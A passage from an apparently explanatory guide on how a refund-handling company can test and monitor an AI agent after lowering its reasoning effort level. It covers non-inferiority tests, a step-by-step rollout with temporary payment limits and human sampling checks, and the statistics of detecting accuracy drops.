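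Leaving the old results out of the estimate is the safest choice when mistakes are severe or hard to undo, or when the model or harness changed along with the effort level. It's also reasonable when new checks take little work. The company should still keep the data, because the old requests and the clerk's decisions make up its test set.

Keeping the results at full value is defensible if the agent has passed a non-inferiority test with a margin based on harm and the serious error types haven't become more common. It can also be defensible without a full test if the change barely affected the amount of reasoning. The robot-programming agent, for example, used about the same number of reasoning tokens after researchers cut its budget by seven-eighths. Nearly equal token counts before and after the change, measured on the company's own requests, would be good evidence that the amount of reasoning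 barely changed.

The company can give the old record partial weight between the change and the completed test if mistakes are minor and reversible. It has to choose the weight before it sees the new results, and it should report the estimate at several weights. It shouldn't use the old record this way to estimate rare, severe errors. A high-effort agent's record of never cancelling an order is weak evidence that a low-effort agent won't cancel one, and giving that record even a small weight could make the estimate look reassuring.

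### A procedure for lowering effort

The refund company could combine these methods as follows.

1. Set the model version and effort level explicitly for the main agent, its helpers and any add-ons. Start the configuration log while the agent is still at high effort.
2. Write down the margin, the severe errors, the outcome categories and the number of runs. Decide what will happen if the agent passes or fails, and don't stop early because the first results look good. Repeated looks at the data give a bad configuration extra chances to pass.
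3. Run the old requests in a test environment, with at least two sets of runs at high effort and one at low effort, in random order.
4. Compare the high-effort runs with each other. Then check the stop reasons, because truncated answers call for a higher cap and a new run. Only then compare low effort with high.
5. If low effort fails the test, keep high effort, or use low effort only for kinds of request where a fresh test supports it. Choosing those kinds from the same results that suggested them would favour the ones that did well by luck.
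6. If low effort passes, use it on real requests with temporary limits. Remove the permission to cancel orders, have the harness search for earlier claims before every payment, and hold payments for a day so that the clerk can stop them. The clerk approves every payment above 25 euros and checks a random 200 of the first month's 2,000 decisions.
7. Return to high effort after any severe error, or if the clerk finds 30 or more mistakes among the 200. If accuracy is still 90%, the second rule will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. It will catch a fall to 80% about 97% of the time.
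8. Lift one limit at a time. After a month without problems, the company might stop holding small payments but leave the agent without permission to cancel orders, since 200 checks can't rule out a rate of 1%.
9. Repeat the test when the log shows a different model, effort level, harness or prompt. Compare the new configuration with the one the clerk originally checked.

The monthly check of 200 decisions reliably detects only large drops in accuracy. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, twice the loss the company can accept, the rule of 30 mistakes would detect it only about 23% of the time. The paired test, run before the change, therefore has to detect smaller losses.

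If the provider changes the effort level without warning, the company should explicitly set the old level if it still can, and otherwise apply the temporary limits the same day. It should keep a separate record of decisions made since the change, and the clerk should check a sample of them.

The company should make its two sets of high-effort runs while the agent is working well, and save the complete results, because the old configuration may no longer exist when it wants to compare. Some Claude Code users had this problem when Anthropic removed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.
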